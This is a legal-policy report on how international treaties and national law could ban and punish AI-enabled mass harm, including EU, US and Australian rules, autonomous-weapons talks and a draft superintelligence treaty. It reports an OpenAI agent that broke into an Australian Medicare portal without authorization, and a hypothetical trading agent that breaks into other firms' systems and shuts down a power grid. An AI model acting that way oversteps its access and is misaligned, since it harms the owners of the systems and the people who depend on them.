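The least disputed effect of the Martens Clause is to rule out the argument that an army may use any weapon no treaty forbids. Lawyers disagree about whether it does more. On a cautious reading, it confirms that custom still applies and helps judges interpret unclear rules. On a bold reading, it could make a weapon illegal simply because the weapon shocks the public conscience.

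The bold reading has had little success in court. When the International Court of Justice considered nuclear weapons in 1996, it called the Martens Clause an effective way to deal with rapidly changing military technology, but couldn't agree that using nuclear weapons is always unlawful. It is also unclear how to measure public conscience. Campaigners can cite surveys in which most people oppose killer robots, but people may answer differently if the alternative is sending their own soldiers to die. The clause applies only in war, so it doesn't cover a virus or blackout in peacetime.

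### When a company's act counts as the state's own

In the situations covered so far, the state is at fault for failing to control someone else. Its position is worse if the company's conduct legally counts as the state's own, because the state then directly breaks any rule that the conduct violates.

The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, which Chesterman says states now accept as custom, set out whose conduct a state is responsible for. A state is responsible for its own officials and for private contractors exercising governmental authority, even if they exceed their instructions. Chesterman concludes that this would cover AI systems used by agencies and their contractors, even if a system went beyond its intended limits. A state is also responsible for a private group that acts on its instructions or under its direction or control.

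The test for control is strict. In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the judges required proof that Serbia had effective control of the operations in which the killings took place. Paying and arming the killers wasn't enough. An AI company's conduct therefore doesn't become the state's merely because the government subsidises it, regulates it or buys its products. A break-in to a foreign power grid is attributable to the state if its intelligence agency ordered the company to carry it out, but almost certainly not if the company's AI agent broke in by itself while trading electricity.

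### The blackout case, with the state as defendant

In the earlier blackout example, a company released an electricity-trading agent that had broken into other firms' systems in tests, and several hundred people died when the agent shut down a neighbouring country's grid. Suppose the two countries have no AI treaty but both accept the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, though many states do not. The neighbour sues the state where the company is based.

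First, the neighbour must prove that the agent caused the blackout and that the company ran it from the host state's territory. The best evidence is in the company's logs. If the host state refuses to hand them over, the judges may draw inferences, as they did about the Albanian lookouts, but they would still need convincing facts. Chesterman proposes a red line that would help, requiring every AI system to be traceable to someone with a presence in at least one state.

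Nobody in government told the agent to attack, so the neighbour would have to base this claim on the host state's own failure to prevent the harm. It would have to rely on the no-harm rule and persuade the judges that the rule covers software. The deaths easily meet the threshold of significant harm. The host state might say that it never saw the test results and couldn't have foreseen the attack. That defence would be good if the state had required companies to report dangerous tests and this one had lied, but poor if the government had heard about similar break-ins and never asked for any results.

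The neighbour must then show what a careful state would have done. Requiring independent testing before release seems reasonable for an agent that trades on electricity markets, particularly in a rich country with technical experts. If the host state did not require it, the judges might find a breach, but to claim compensation for the deaths, the neighbour would still have to show that the breach caused them.

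In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the judges awarded no compensation because they couldn't be sufficiently certain that the genocide would have been averted if Serbia had tried to prevent it. If independent testers would have had a 40% chance (an invented figure) of catching the agent's fault, the agent would probably have gone on sale anyway, so the neighbour could win on the breach and get nothing for the deaths. In the climate opinion, the judges kept the requirement of a "sufficiently direct and certain" link but called it flexible. They had also eased the burden in 2022, when they made Uganda prove that it hadn't caused particular injuries in a part of Congo it had occupied. But a host state doesn't control a private company as fully as an army controls occupied land, so the neighbour couldn't count on the same treatment.

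The neighbour's best claim might concern the first hours of the blackout. If its engineers traced the attack by nine in the morning and warned the host government, the host would have actual knowledge, as Albania did. If the host could then have had the agent switched off by ten but waited two days, the neighbour could claim for the people who died because the power stayed off after ten. It would not have to prove what a safety test would have found the year before.

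## Can national law apply a ban before international enforcement exists?

A country that sues over a blackout may wait years for a judgment, and the person who caused it may never face an international court. National legal systems already have the police, prosecutors and regulators that international law lacks, and their courts don't need defendants' consent to try them. If every country made AI-enabled mass harm a crime and prosecuted it, an international ban could work without its own enforcer. Governments have come closest to doing this with biological weapons.

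### Turning a treaty into a crime

Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention requires each member to "prohibit and prevent" the making and keeping of germ weapons anywhere under its control. It doesn't mention criminal penalties, so each government decides what measures are necessary. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter because its members must pass criminal laws that also cover their citizens abroad.

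Britain passed a criminal law on germ weapons in 1974, but the United States didn't have one until 1990, fifteen years after it ratified the Biological Weapons Convention. The American law made having germs a crime only if the owner wanted them as a weapon. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a white supremacist in Ohio, ordered plague bacteria by mail from a supplier in Maryland. Prosecutors would have struggled to prove he wanted a weapon, and they charged him with fraud over the order instead. He got probation. Congress then tightened the rules on shipping dangerous germs, and in 2001 it made it a crime to possess them in a type or quantity that no peaceful purpose justifies. Japan did not ban making the nerve gas sarin until April 1995, a month after Aum Shinrikyo released it on the Tokyo subway.

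The UN Security Council adopted resolution 1540 in April 2004, after the exposure of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's black market in nuclear technology. It requires every UN member, including those outside the weapons treaties, to "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" against private people and groups that make, acquire, possess or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The laws must also cover anyone who attempts this, helps with it or pays for it.

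The resolution also requires states to control related materials, which it defines to include technology on their national control lists. A government that listed an AI model for designing viruses would therefore have to control it, but the resolution doesn't require any government to list one.

More than 180 of the 193 UN members have sent the Security Council's 1540 committee at least one report. The committee counted about 140 states with laws against private weapons programmes in 2011, up from 65 in 2006. Such fast progress on an unwelcome duty suggests that a binding order to legislate can work without a penalty for ignoring it. But the committee mostly reviews what governments tell it, and having a law doesn't mean that anyone in the country could recognise a suspicious laboratory.

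The Council could use the same method to bind countries that would never sign an AI treaty, but the United States and China could each veto this.

### Can any country prosecute?

National courts normally try crimes that have some link to their country, but universal jurisdiction allows them to try certain grave crimes regardless of where they happened or the nationality of the people involved. In January 2022, judges in Koblenz, Germany, sentenced Anwar Raslan, a former Syrian intelligence officer, to life in prison for crimes against humanity at a Damascus detention centre. No international court could have tried him, because Syria hadn't joined the ICC and Russia and China had vetoed a Security Council referral.

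German police could arrest Raslan because he had moved to Germany. Suspects who stay in their own country or hold high enough office are usually safe from foreign prosecution. In 2002 the International Court of Justice held that Belgium had broken international law by issuing an arrest warrant for the serving foreign minister of Congo. Belgium largely gave up its broad universal jurisdiction law the next year, after the United States responded to complaints against American officials by threatening to move NATO's headquarters out of Brussels.

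Universal jurisdiction would help most in the weapon case, if a commander deliberately sent machines to kill civilians and later travelled abroad. It would help much less with hacking into a power grid or making a virus at home, because it generally covers only genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes, torture and piracy. However, a few treaties, such as the one on terrorist bombings, require members to extradite or prosecute a suspect they find on their territory.

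### The European bans that came before the fines

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, but its duties and penalties started on different dates. As a result, there were two periods when companies had legal duties but regulators could not use the Act to punish them for breaking those duties.

| Date | What began | Who could impose a fine under the Act? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The bans in Article 5 | Nobody |
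| 2 August 2025 | Fines for breaking Article 5, and duties on general-purpose models | National authorities for Article 5, nobody for the model duties |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers over general-purpose models | The Commission as well |
| 2 December 2026 | Added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material | National authorities |

Article 5 covers practices such as harmful manipulation, scoring people by their social behaviour, and most live facial recognition by police in public places. It doesn't deal with mass killing, and the Act exempts military uses. Article 5 is still useful as a recent example of a ban without a penalty in a place with working courts.

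Two days after the bans took effect, the European Commission published guidelines explaining them. It said the bans were already binding and had "direct effect", meaning that people could rely on them in national courts and ask a judge to stop a banned practice even before any regulator could impose a fine. The guidelines also helped companies work out what to stop. For example, a call centre may not use AI to read its employees' emotions, but the same article doesn't forbid using it to read customers' emotions.

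No judgment enforcing Article 5 in those first six months seems to have become public. This could mean that companies complied, that victims didn't know an AI system was involved, or that nobody wanted to pay for the first case. Companies didn't have to report dropping a banned product, so it is hard to tell which.

The clearest challenge to Article 5 came from the Hungarian government. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people at banned events, which in practice included the Budapest Pride march. Campaigners argued that this broke the Act and asked the Commission to intervene. Whether they were right depended partly on whether the Hungarian system counted as "real-time" identification. The march took place on 28 June, before any authority had ruled, and police later said they wouldn't punish those who attended. That decision probably had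 more to do with the size of the crowd, well over 100,000 people, than with Article 5.

From August 2025, a company that broke Article 5 of the EU AI Act risked a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. But many governments missed the deadline for naming the authorities that would impose the fines. A company that stopped its violations before August also probably couldn't be fined for them, because EU law doesn't allow a punishment that didn't exist at the time of the act.

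The duties on general-purpose models relate more closely to mass harm. Companies with the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The risks listed in a code of practice published in July 2025 include loss of human control and help with cyber attacks or chemical and biological weapons. The Commission said it would treat companies that signed the code but fell short as acting in good faith during the first year, and would enforce the duties with fines from August 2026.

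OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others signed the code. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, complaining of legal uncertainty. Meta still had to obey the Act, but without the Commission's promise. The firms that signed did so a year before anyone could fine them. They were willing to prepare for a duty with a known enforcement date, though they may also have wanted a simple way to prove compliance later. This is decent evidence that a ban can change behaviour before its penalties begin, but only when companies expect penalties soon.

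The bans added for December 2026 shouldn't have the same gap, because the rules on fines for Article 5 were already in force. The amending law that added them also postponed the Act's duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Lawmakers can postpone penalties too, so companies have reason to doubt a penalty date that is still years away.

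### American state laws and a voluntary accord

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large AI developers will have to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The duties and fines begin together, so New York won't have a period like Europe's in which breaking the rules is unlawful but carries no fine. The drawback is that developers can ignore these rules until 2027 without violating the Act. Illinois has also passed a law whose duties start later.

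The bill that New York's legislature first passed would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. The governor instead negotiated a version based on transparency and reporting. That version is easier to enforce, because an official can check whether a report arrived on time far more easily than judge whether a risk was reasonable. But a company could publish its plan, report every incident promptly and still release a dangerous model.

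On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on powerful AI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". Trump called it morally binding, but it creates no legal duty. American consumer law might still apply if a company falsely told the public that an audit had taken place. The company would then be liable for the false statement rather than for the danger its AI posed. Harris was similarly convicted of fraud, not of keeping plague bacteria at home.

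### An AI agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent accessed files on an Australian government website without authorization. Nobody was hurt, but the case tests whether existing national law can deal with an AI agent that breaks into a system when nobody ordered it to.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament, dates the breach to the early hours of 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent was running without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

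OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, during a review of "billions" of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed a Services Australia inbox for tips from the public. Services Australia is the agency in charge of Medicare. Staff saw the message the next day, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend" and that it had found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the inquiry would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach.

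### Which offence fits?

In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, the lawyer Blaine Hattie identifies a possible offence, unauthorised access to restricted data, though he doesn't claim that anyone committed it. It is section 478.1 of Australia's Criminal Code, which parliament added through the Parliament of Australia's *Cybercrime Act 2001* (2001), and it carries up to two years in prison. In the wording as of 2004, a prosecutor has to prove that:

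1. a person caused unauthorised access to data protected by an access control system;
2. the person intended to cause that access;
3. the person knew it was unauthorised;
4. the data belonged to the federal government or the access went through a telecommunications service.

The section was still in the Code in February 2026, as the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Criminal Code Act 1995* (1995) shows.

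The fourth point is easy to prove, and the prosecutor doesn't have to show that anyone knew whose data it was. The first should be provable too, because under the Act a person causes access if their conduct "substantially contributes" to it, and OpenAI built the agent and set it running. A defence lawyer might dispute whether an access control system really protected these particular files. It wouldn't matter much that OpenAI's staff were in another country, because the offence also covers conduct abroad that has a result in Australia. This is ordinary jurisdiction over harm at home, so Australia wouldn't need universal jurisdiction.

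Intention and knowledge are much harder to prove, and there are three candidates for having them. Hattie explains that the agent has no legal personality and "cannot hold intent or knowledge at all". The employee who started the test presumably wanted an answer about medical spending and did not know that the agent would break into a government website to find one.

That leaves the company, and Australian law is unusually broad in letting a court attribute intention to a company whose corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. A prosecutor would have a reasonable case if emails showed that managers knew their agents broke into websites and considered this an acceptable way to finish a task. No such evidence about the June incident has become public, and the attack on Hugging Face, which made the danger obvious, came a month later. A similar break-in now would look much worse,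 but a company can knowingly risk unauthorised access without intending it.

The penalty would also have been tiny for a company of OpenAI's size. Under Australia's general sentencing rules, the maximum fine for a company is about A$200,000 if the offence is punishable by two years in prison. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who wants OpenAI prosecuted, describes it as a trillion-dollar company.

For a blackout, prosecutors would look first at a more serious offence, section 477.2, which carries up to ten years in prison. It covers someone who alters data and is reckless about whether this will impair a computer system's data, so prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that anyone wanted the power to fail. But they would still have to prove that the person knew the alteration was unauthorised, which they couldn't do for an executive who didn't know his agent was in the grid's computers.

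### What has the inquiry found?

In September Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the incident "definitely does raise questions about whether the law has been broken", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A government taskforce was to consider whether to refer it to the police. Nobody has been charged. By early November the Australian Federal Police had received no formal report of a crime, had not opened an investigation and saw no need for further action at that stage, according to their statement to a parliamentary inquiry, quoted in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

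HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law, but no court ruling or published official finding supports this. The police statement shows only that nobody investigated, and the government hasn't released its review of the incident. When journalists asked Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it hadn't technically broken the law, he didn't answer directly.

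The incident weakens the claim that national law can simply replace international enforcement. Australia had a relevant offence, a police force and a company that admitted what had happened, yet it didn't open a criminal investigation. This may be partly because the harm was minor, as Albanese described it. But prosecutors would have had the same trouble proving intent if the agent had shut down hospitals.

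On 10 November the Australian government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all. One was that officials consider a "failure to prevent" offence. As quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the offence would apply when an AI model does harm and its developer "fails to take reasonable steps" to prevent it. Since 2024, Australia has had a similar offence for companies whose staff or agents bribe foreign officials.

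This would largely avoid the need to prove a guilty mind, because the court would examine the company's precautions instead. In the Medicare case, it could ask why OpenAI let an agent without the usual safeguards use the live internet. In the invented blackout case, the chief executive had read test results showing that the agent broke into other firms' systems, so his company would find it very hard to argue that its precautions were reasonable. Whether he could go to prison would depend on how the law was drafted. Walsh argues that executives must be personally liable because it is almost impossible to fine such wealthy companies enough.

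Two security specialists quoted by Information Age are more doubtful about how much the law can do. Laura Ellis of Arctic Wolf thinks liability would encourage better testing but wouldn't stop agents from going rogue, which she considers at least as much an engineering problem. Andrew Kay of Illumio says the threat of prosecution hasn't prevented much in cybersecurity so far. His point applies more to criminals who hide abroad than to a company with offices, customers and a reputation to protect.

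Australia also plans to create a regulator that can impose "significant penalties" and to require prompt incident reporting. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament in October that they would welcome a reporting law and acknowledged that reporting to the government was currently voluntary, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The review suggests legal protection for companies that come forward. This would mean forgoing some penalties to get information, which is probably worthwhile because the government didn't notice the June breach until the company told it.

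None of this is law yet. The Australian government expects to introduce its bill in 2027, and a new offence couldn't fairly apply to what happened in June 2026. The offence would work best against companies like OpenAI, which does business in Australia and sent an executive to apologise to its parliament. A developer with no staff or assets there could ignore an Australian fine unless its home country agreed to help collect it.

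## Which international bans on AI are proposed, and why have they stalled?

Only an international agreement could bind the armies and developers that one country's laws can't reach. By late November 2026, governments had not adopted a treaty that bans any AI-enabled mass harm by name. They had come closest to adopting one on autonomous weapons.

### Autonomous weapons and the Geneva conference

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which they can add a protocol for each weapon they want to ban or restrict, as they did to ban blinding lasers. The talks began in 2014, and from 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts worked on them under a narrow mandate. The group was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (UN, 2025), without deciding whether the instrument would be binding.

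The drafts the experts discussed in 2025 would forbid weapons that no army could use lawfully, such as one that nobody can direct at a specific military target. They would require "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over other autonomous weapons, for example through limits on target types, area and duration. The ban mostly repeats existing law. The limits would do more to prevent mass harm, because a weapon that must switch off after an hour can kill fewer people than one that operates in a city for weeks.

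Before the March 2026 session, Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament project that follows the talks, reported that some participants wanted to restore language on predictability, traceability and reliability that governments had already agreed to. The experts still adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a UN transcript.

Support for a treaty was growing. The women's peace organisation WILPF counted more than 40 states willing to negotiate on the draft at the start of the March session and more than 70 by the end of that week. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call for negotiations, according to the Red Cross statement quoted by A News.

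The convention's members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the draft. The table gives the main positions, as described in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* and Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*.

| Who | What they wanted |
|---|---|
| UN Secretary-General António Guterres | A binding treaty, originally by the end of 2026 |
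| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | An immediate start to negotiations |
| International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) | Binding rules within a year |
| France | A mix of binding and non-binding measures |
| United States | Up to five years of talks, with no commitment to a binding result |
| Russia | No mandate to negotiate binding rules |

The positions of some other governments are less clear. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian account of The Guardian's reporting, lists European and NATO countries, China and Iran as supporting a new protocol or open to one. It also lists Britain, France, Germany, Turkey, Japan and South Korea as preferring a non-binding agreement. The lists overlap, perhaps because some governments were willing to negotiate but didn't want a binding treaty.

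Russia slowed the conference with procedural objections. On the Monday it objected to observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, so the delegates had to talk informally. On the Thursday it demanded changes to parts of the report that had nothing to do with autonomous weapons. It had done something similar three years earlier, when a dispute over the rules of procedure took up more than a day (Stop Killer Robots, *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls*, 2023).

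Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegates objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate is for experts to "develop" an instrument instead. Other reports give the verb as "elaborate". Either word lets a government take part for two years without accepting that the result will be a treaty.

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a significant achievement, while campaigners called it watered down. It is progress in that the experts may now write the instrument itself and not just a list of its elements, but any member can still block the result in 2028.

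### Why one state can stop the rest

The convention has 128 members and decides by consensus, so a single formal objection defeats a proposal. If each member had a 99% chance of accepting a text and decided independently (both assumptions are invented), the chance that all 128 would accept it would be 0.99^128, or about 28%. Real governments influence one another, and small ones often give way, but Russia doesn't have to give way. A member can also threaten a veto to weaken a text it would eventually have accepted.

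Consensus has an advantage, because a protocol can pass only if the states whose armies it would restrain at least acquiesce. The 163 states in the General Assembly could start a separate negotiation and decide by majority, much as other groups of states left this forum to ban landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. But the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty and would probably stay out of this one too.

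The ICRC (2026) argues that waiting makes agreement harder, and it cites the ban on blinding lasers as proof that states can act before a weapon spreads. States may already be late on autonomous weapons, since Mother Jones reports that many drones in Ukraine use AI to steer the last 500 metres to a target. But the Los Angeles Times' *Race to rein in killer robots intensifies as AI weapons advance* noted before the conference that the UN and the Red Cross had not confirmed any use of fully autonomous weapons in battle. If they are right to be cautious, there may still be time for a narrow ban on machines that target people. They are not asking for a ban on every autonomous weapon.

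Delay also gives the weapons time to spread beyond states. The UN human rights office has warned that weapons designed to target people could become available to armed groups and criminals unless states ban them, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

### General agreements on AI

The other international agreements on AI cover much more ground but forbid very little.

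The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature on 5 September 2024. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed that day, but signatories aren't bound by the convention until they ratify it. It takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members. The convention excludes national defence and lets governments exempt work that protects national security, so it wouldn't cover the weapon case.

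Article 16 of the Framework Convention requires each party only to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on AI uses it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government could therefore consider a ban on models that help people make viruses, decide against it and still comply. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI website, overstates this when it describes the convention as including a moratorium on AI that is incompatible with human rights.

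In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in general. The Assembly asked states not to use AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law, but the resolution isn't binding and doesn't cover military uses. In August 2025 the Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who are to summarise the evidence on AI, and a Global Dialogue, in which governments discuss how to govern it. The panel can help governments agree on the facts, but neither body can adopt a binding rule.

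Governments also disagree about which dangers matter. Renata Dwan, who helped negotiate the UN's Global Digital Compact of 2024, told Mark Leon Goldberg that developing countries had wanted to talk about access to AI and its use for development. Some suspected rich countries of using "safety" as an excuse to withhold the technology, as they thought had happened with nuclear power. She sees more agreement on safety now. But the suspicion would return quickly if a treaty froze the current distribution of chips and models.

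The United States and China have made a few promises to each other. In 2024 their presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's statement called the dialogue simply the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026). Antena 3 reports that, by the American account, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed human control of autonomous weapons when they met the week of the Geneva conference.

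None of this is a ban, but an incident channel could matter a good deal in the infrastructure case. If an American AI agent shut down part of the Chinese grid on its own, an American official could use the channel to explain within minutes that nobody had ordered an attack. Whether the Chinese government believed this would depend on what it already thought of American intentions. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit*, Nathan Paxton worries about this kind of suspicion with biological weapons. American politicians and executives speak of keeping an AI lead over China while warning that AI could end humanity. Paxton thinks China might read this as a threat and also change its view of what the United States would do with pathogens.

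### The red lines call

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), which the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society manage, asks governments to agree on international red lines and make them operational, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. Its more than 300 prominent signatories include Nobel laureates, former heads of state and senior staff at AI companies. They want enforcement to start at the same time as the ban, with national regulators punishing violations and an international body verifying compliance.

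The campaign doesn't endorse a particular list, but its examples include bans on:

- giving AI authority over nuclear launches
- using weapons that kill people without meaningful human control
- deploying AI systems that help people develop weapons of mass destruction
- releasing, without controls, AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure
- building AI systems that copy or significantly improve themselves without authorisation.

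Most governments could support these bans in principle, which is the campaign's strongest argument that agreement is possible. But drafting them would be harder than it looks from the list. "Help," for example, is hard to define, because a model that explains how viruses spread helps a weapons maker in some sense, as a textbook does. One example would forbid releasing agents that find and exploit software flaws faster than defenders can fix them. A company can't know before release whether an agent will do this, because it depends partly on how quickly everyone else updates their computers.

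The campaign hoped that governments would endorse some initial red lines at a summit in India in February 2026 and define a fuller set at the UN dialogue in Geneva in July. It also hoped that by the end of the year, either a General Assembly resolution would invite negotiations or a group of willing states would start them. The progress the campaign reports is useful preparation, but not an agreement between governments. It lists six workshops in five countries and contact with diplomats from more than twenty. Workshop participants repeatedly identified the same six areas of risk, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control.

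### A draft treaty against superintelligence

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group whose leaders think that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft of fifteen articles. No government has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will doesn't yet exist.

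Article I bans the development of superintelligence, which Article II defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system for that ability, so the working rules in Article IV limit the number of computing operations used in training.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | Free |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
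| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Banned |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the maximum. Companies could keep running their existing models but couldn't train new ones on that scale.

Article V requires owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a facility open to inspection. The H100 is an Nvidia chip widely used to train AI, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At a realistic speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would reach 10²² operations in 7.3 days but need two years to reach 10²⁴. Breaking the ban with a small hidden cluster would therefore be slow.

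The calculation holds only if training methods don't improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After two years of such progress, the hidden cluster could match today's 10²⁴ model in about 81 days instead of two years. Article VIII therefore bans research into more efficient training, which may be the most intrusive part of the plan. States would have to monitor thousands of researchers, whose new ideas are much easier to hide than a data centre.

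Other articles deal with verification and enforcement. Parties would declare their clusters within 120 days, accept continuous monitoring and switch off any AI hardware whose use nobody could verify. They would also protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. A party that withdrew would have to give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters. Article XII would let parties sabotage or bomb facilities as a last resort, even in countries that never joined.

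Article XII would be hard to reconcile with existing law. A treaty can't remove the rights of a country that hasn't joined it, and the UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The draft appeals to self-defence, but many lawyers would deny that training a model is an armed attack, or close enough to one to justify a strike.

The draft also has a veto problem, because a surprise inspection needs the consensus of an Executive Council that at first consists only of the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues partly compensate for this by having both countries keep inspectors at declared sites and use their own spies. But if China had a secret data centre, it could block the inspection, and the American government would have to choose between trusting its intelligence and attacking.

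Although verification is central to the treaty, Scher and colleagues' possible route to it begins with promises. In the opening stage, the United States and China would renounce certain uses of AI and promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyber attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals. They would make this promise without waiting for verification, which they would work on at the same time.

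### Must the great powers agree first?

In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, James Lewis (2026) thinks calls for a treaty on AI and biological weapons are disconnected from reality. He says the major powers must first share a sense of threat and agree that they need to act. The leaders who negotiated nuclear arms control remembered the Second World War and had been through the Cuban Missile Crisis. Lewis sees no comparable fear of AI, and he thinks China believes it can manage the risk without pausing development.

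He also wants few participants, because each additional one makes agreement harder. He therefore would not start at the UN, and he would not let company executives take part as equals. He warns that a government may negotiate only to slow its rival down, and says China used to propose limits on conventional arms that covered American weapons but not its own.

Lewis's case is strongest for rules that would make a country lose its lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped advancing, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A compute limit that only cautious countries obeyed would therefore change who built the most powerful systems but wouldn't stop them from being built. The Geneva conference also supports his case, because Russia blocked a negotiating mandate that a large majority of states wanted.

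Supporters of an early ban can answer that waiting for verification may mean never having a ban. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors after half a century. If its drafters had insisted on them, there might still be no general treaty against possessing germ weapons. An early ban also defines a crime that a later court can try, and countries can adopt it before companies and armies have much to lose from it.

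The Cuban Missile Crisis is also an uncomfortable model because it frightened the American and Soviet governments into serious negotiation without killing millions of people, whereas the shock that creates a shared fear of engineered viruses might be an epidemic. Scher and colleagues add that chips are spreading and that limits on training work only if they come before someone trains a dangerous model. After that, governments would also have to control who runs it.

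The two positions conflict more over computing power than over biological weapons. Lewis thinks the usual reasons for not using biological weapons still apply with AI, so governments shouldn't need a crisis before they promise not to make them with AI. He could reasonably reply that the Biological Weapons Convention already contains most of that promise, and that he would rather ask what existing agreements lack. In March 2026, the inspectorate for the Chemical Weapons Convention began listing ways people could misuse AI to make chemical weapons, which may close gaps faster than a new treaty would.

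Lewis is probably right that compute limits and a ban on autonomous weapons need the consent of the leading powers. But that doesn't show that those powers have to agree on inspections before they accept a ban.

### Drafting a ban that can bind early

Governments that want a ban to start before its inspectors do have to choose carefully what it forbids.

A ban on a result, such as using AI to shut down a hospital's electricity, can be binding immediately because nobody has to measure an AI model to understand the ban. But a violation may become clear only after patients have died. Drafters can partly fix this by also banning preparations to cause that result, as the Biological Weapons Convention does with germs.

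A ban on a capability or behaviour applies before harm occurs, but someone has to test systems for that capability or behaviour. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* recommends defining what is clearly allowed and clearly forbidden, then using cases to narrow the grey area between them. Self-replication suits this method because a tester can see whether a system has copied itself. "Power-seeking" is much harder to define, since an agent that asks for more computing time may only be trying to finish its work.

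The same essay would require developers to prove that their systems will obey the prohibitions, even if nobody yet knows how to do so. It compares them to nuclear plant operators, who must show that an accident is extremely unlikely before they start a reactor. That standard is fair for a machine that could kill millions, but the essay concedes that the developers of many current language models "probably" could not meet it. A government that signed such a rule and applied it strictly would be banning much of today's AI industry, and it would be better for the drafters to say so before governments sign.

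A limit on compute is easier to check than a limit on behaviour, but compute is only a rough guide to danger. A small model trained on biological data with far fewer than 10²² operations might still help someone design a virus.

The ban and the inspections can also start on separate dates. States could outlaw AI-made pathogens on the day a treaty enters into force and give themselves three years to agree on inspections. But they might never finish, as with the Biological Weapons Convention. A default rule would help, such as the superintelligence draft's requirement that unverifiable hardware be switched off, which gives owners who want to use their chips a reason to make inspection work.

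The conditions for entry into force matter just as much. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and several, including the United States and China, still have not. The Council of Europe's AI treaty needs only five ratifications, but a treaty with five members may not include any country that builds advanced AI. A treaty could start with a few members and apply its most demanding duties only after the leading AI countries had joined.

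A treaty that requires states to criminalise banned conduct lets national courts act while states are still arguing about an international court. Article IX of the superintelligence draft requires each party to penalise banned research but leaves the sentence to national law. The draft could also set a maximum penalty and a deadline for passing the required laws.

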